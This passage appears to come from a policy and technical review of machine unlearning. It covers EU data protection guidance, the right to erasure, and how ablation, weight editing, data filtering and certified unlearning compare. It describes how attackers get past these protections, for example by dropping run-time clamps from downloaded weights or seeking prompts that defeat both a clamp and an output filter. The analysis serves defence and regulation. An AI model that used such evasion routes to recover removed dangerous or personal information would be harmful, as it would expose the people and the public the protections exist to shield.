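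A model that fails the test can still be legal, but data protection law continues to apply to it, so the developer needs a legal basis for using it and must respect people's rights. The EDPB's list of measures that can help includes techniques that try to remove or suppress personal data after training. If a developer trained a model on personal data unlawfully, regulators can order the developer to erase that data or, where that isn't possible, the whole dataset or the model itself. They may consider whether retraining would solve the problem.

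Lawyers still dispute how the right to erasure in Article 17 applies to a trained model. Barez and colleagues observe that the law treats deletion as something that either has or hasn't happened, while existing checks give only probabilities.

Bogen and colleagues point to a 2019 ruling by the EU's highest court as a possible precedent for suppression. The court required Google to remove certain links from search results in EU countries, but not necessarily to delete the underlying data. Google's measures had to prevent people in the EU from reaching the links or at least "seriously discourage" them. If courts took the same view of chatbots, effective suppression could satisfy some requests to remove personal data. But a model may hold that data in its own weights, whereas a search engine mostly links to other people's pages.

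Newer guidance puts more emphasis on who receives the data. The draft of the EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) was open for comments until the end of October. According to Chatzitheodorou's *It's all 'relative'*, it allows the same data to be anonymous for one organisation and personal for another, depending on the means each is likely to use. This fits the inequality, which holds only for stated attackers, but the attackers' outside knowledge is still hard to list. Chatzitheodorou notes that withholding genomic data from a person's relatives does not stop other recipients from using the relatives' genetic information to identify that person.

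Talus (2026), the EDPB's chair, similarly warned in a letter that the measures proposed to anonymise search data may not be enough in other circumstances. The letter concerned rules that would make Google's parent company share that data with competitors. Another draft, the EDPB's *Guidelines 03/2026 on web scraping in the context of generative AI* (2026), suggests filters before and after developers collect data, which would keep some personal information out of models.

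Companies can also be fined for claiming too much. *Who Can Defend Your Anonymised Data?* (Hennis, 2026) reports that Italy fined the health data company IQVIA €7 million over supposedly anonymised data that was not anonymous.

### Whether to demand proof

Glukhov and colleagues want AI safety to follow privacy research, which moved from removing identifiers to differential privacy after linkage attacks. The main argument for a provable guarantee is that it covers attacks nobody has thought of.

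Bogen and colleagues argue that a perfect guarantee may be unnecessary or impose an undue burden. They doubt that unlearning methods will improve much soon, and suggest that courts and regulators ask whether a developer made reasonable best efforts. These could include removing specific data from the model and suppressing related information in its outputs. If something still leaked, regulators would consider whether the developer took reasonable steps to fix it. Their deeper objection is that the general capabilities that make a model useful also make it possible to misuse.

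Barez and colleagues also see unlearning as one part of a wider system of protection. They recommend controlling access according to context, because detailed information about security flaws is valuable to defenders but dangerous in the hands of attackers. They think current tests are inadequate and want evaluations to check whether a model can rebuild a removed capability from the knowledge it still has, including over long conversations and under deliberate attack.

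Statistical guarantees are a compromise. *FROC* (2025) uses a reference sample to calculate an upper limit on the risk that remains after unlearning. The limit holds with a chosen probability, such as 95%, for new test cases drawn from the same distribution. This is more informative than an average score and could work well for accidental leaks to ordinary users, but it doesn't cover attackers, who choose their own prompts.

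Adding layers has the same weakness if developers calculate the combined protection carelessly. Suppose a clamp fails on 10% of prompts and an output filter misses 5% of dangerous answers. If the failures are independent, only 0.5% of prompts get through both. But prompts that defeat the clamp may also produce answers the filter misses, and an attacker will look for those prompts. Layers also depend on the developer's control of the system. As Bogen and colleagues note, a published model cannot enforce filters on its own, so the case for tested layers is much weaker once anyone can download the weights.

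It is reasonable to demand proof that a model won't reveal arbitrary personal values such as identity numbers, because developers lose almost nothing by keeping these out of the training data, and the person concerned may suffer for years if one leaks. For dangerous biology, nobody can currently prove that a useful model stays within a small excess risk, so demanding proof would mean withholding such models or accepting much less useful ones. Some people may think this is justified for the worst dangers. Developers who release a model without proof should describe its protection as tested and name the attackers they tested it against.

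The table shows which parts of the statement each of four methods provides. "Yes" means a method provides the part by proof or by design, and "partly" means it does so only in some cases or in tests. The entries for data filtering assume the filter finds every copy of the identity number. The entries for certified unlearning apply to simple models, because the practical proofs do not yet extend to large language models.

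| Part | Run-time ablation | Weight editing | Data filtering | Certified unlearning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protected information | partly: topics with identifiable features | partly: facts and topics that sample texts describe | yes for the number, partly for biology | yes: a fixed list of records |
| Attackers who hold the weights | no: they can leave the clamp out | partly: the best methods slow relearning | yes for the number, partly for biology | yes |
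| Any auxiliary information | no | no | yes for the number, no for biology | yes, but only for the influence of the records |
| Baseline | partly: usually the original model | partly: sometimes a retrained model | yes: a model that never saw the removed documents | yes: a retrained model |
| Limit on excess risk | no | no | yes for the number, no for biology | yes, compared with retraining |
| Many queries and removals | partly: one method withstood four removals | no: damage can build up | partly: later removals need retraining | yes, until the errors outgrow the added noise |
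| Usefulness | partly: small losses in the best tests | partly: small losses in the best tests | partly: small losses on unrelated tasks | partly: good results for simple models |
| Outside verification | partly: auditors can attack the hosted model | partly: tests can reveal a failure but cannot prove success | partly: auditors can search the training data | partly: auditors must also check the procedure |
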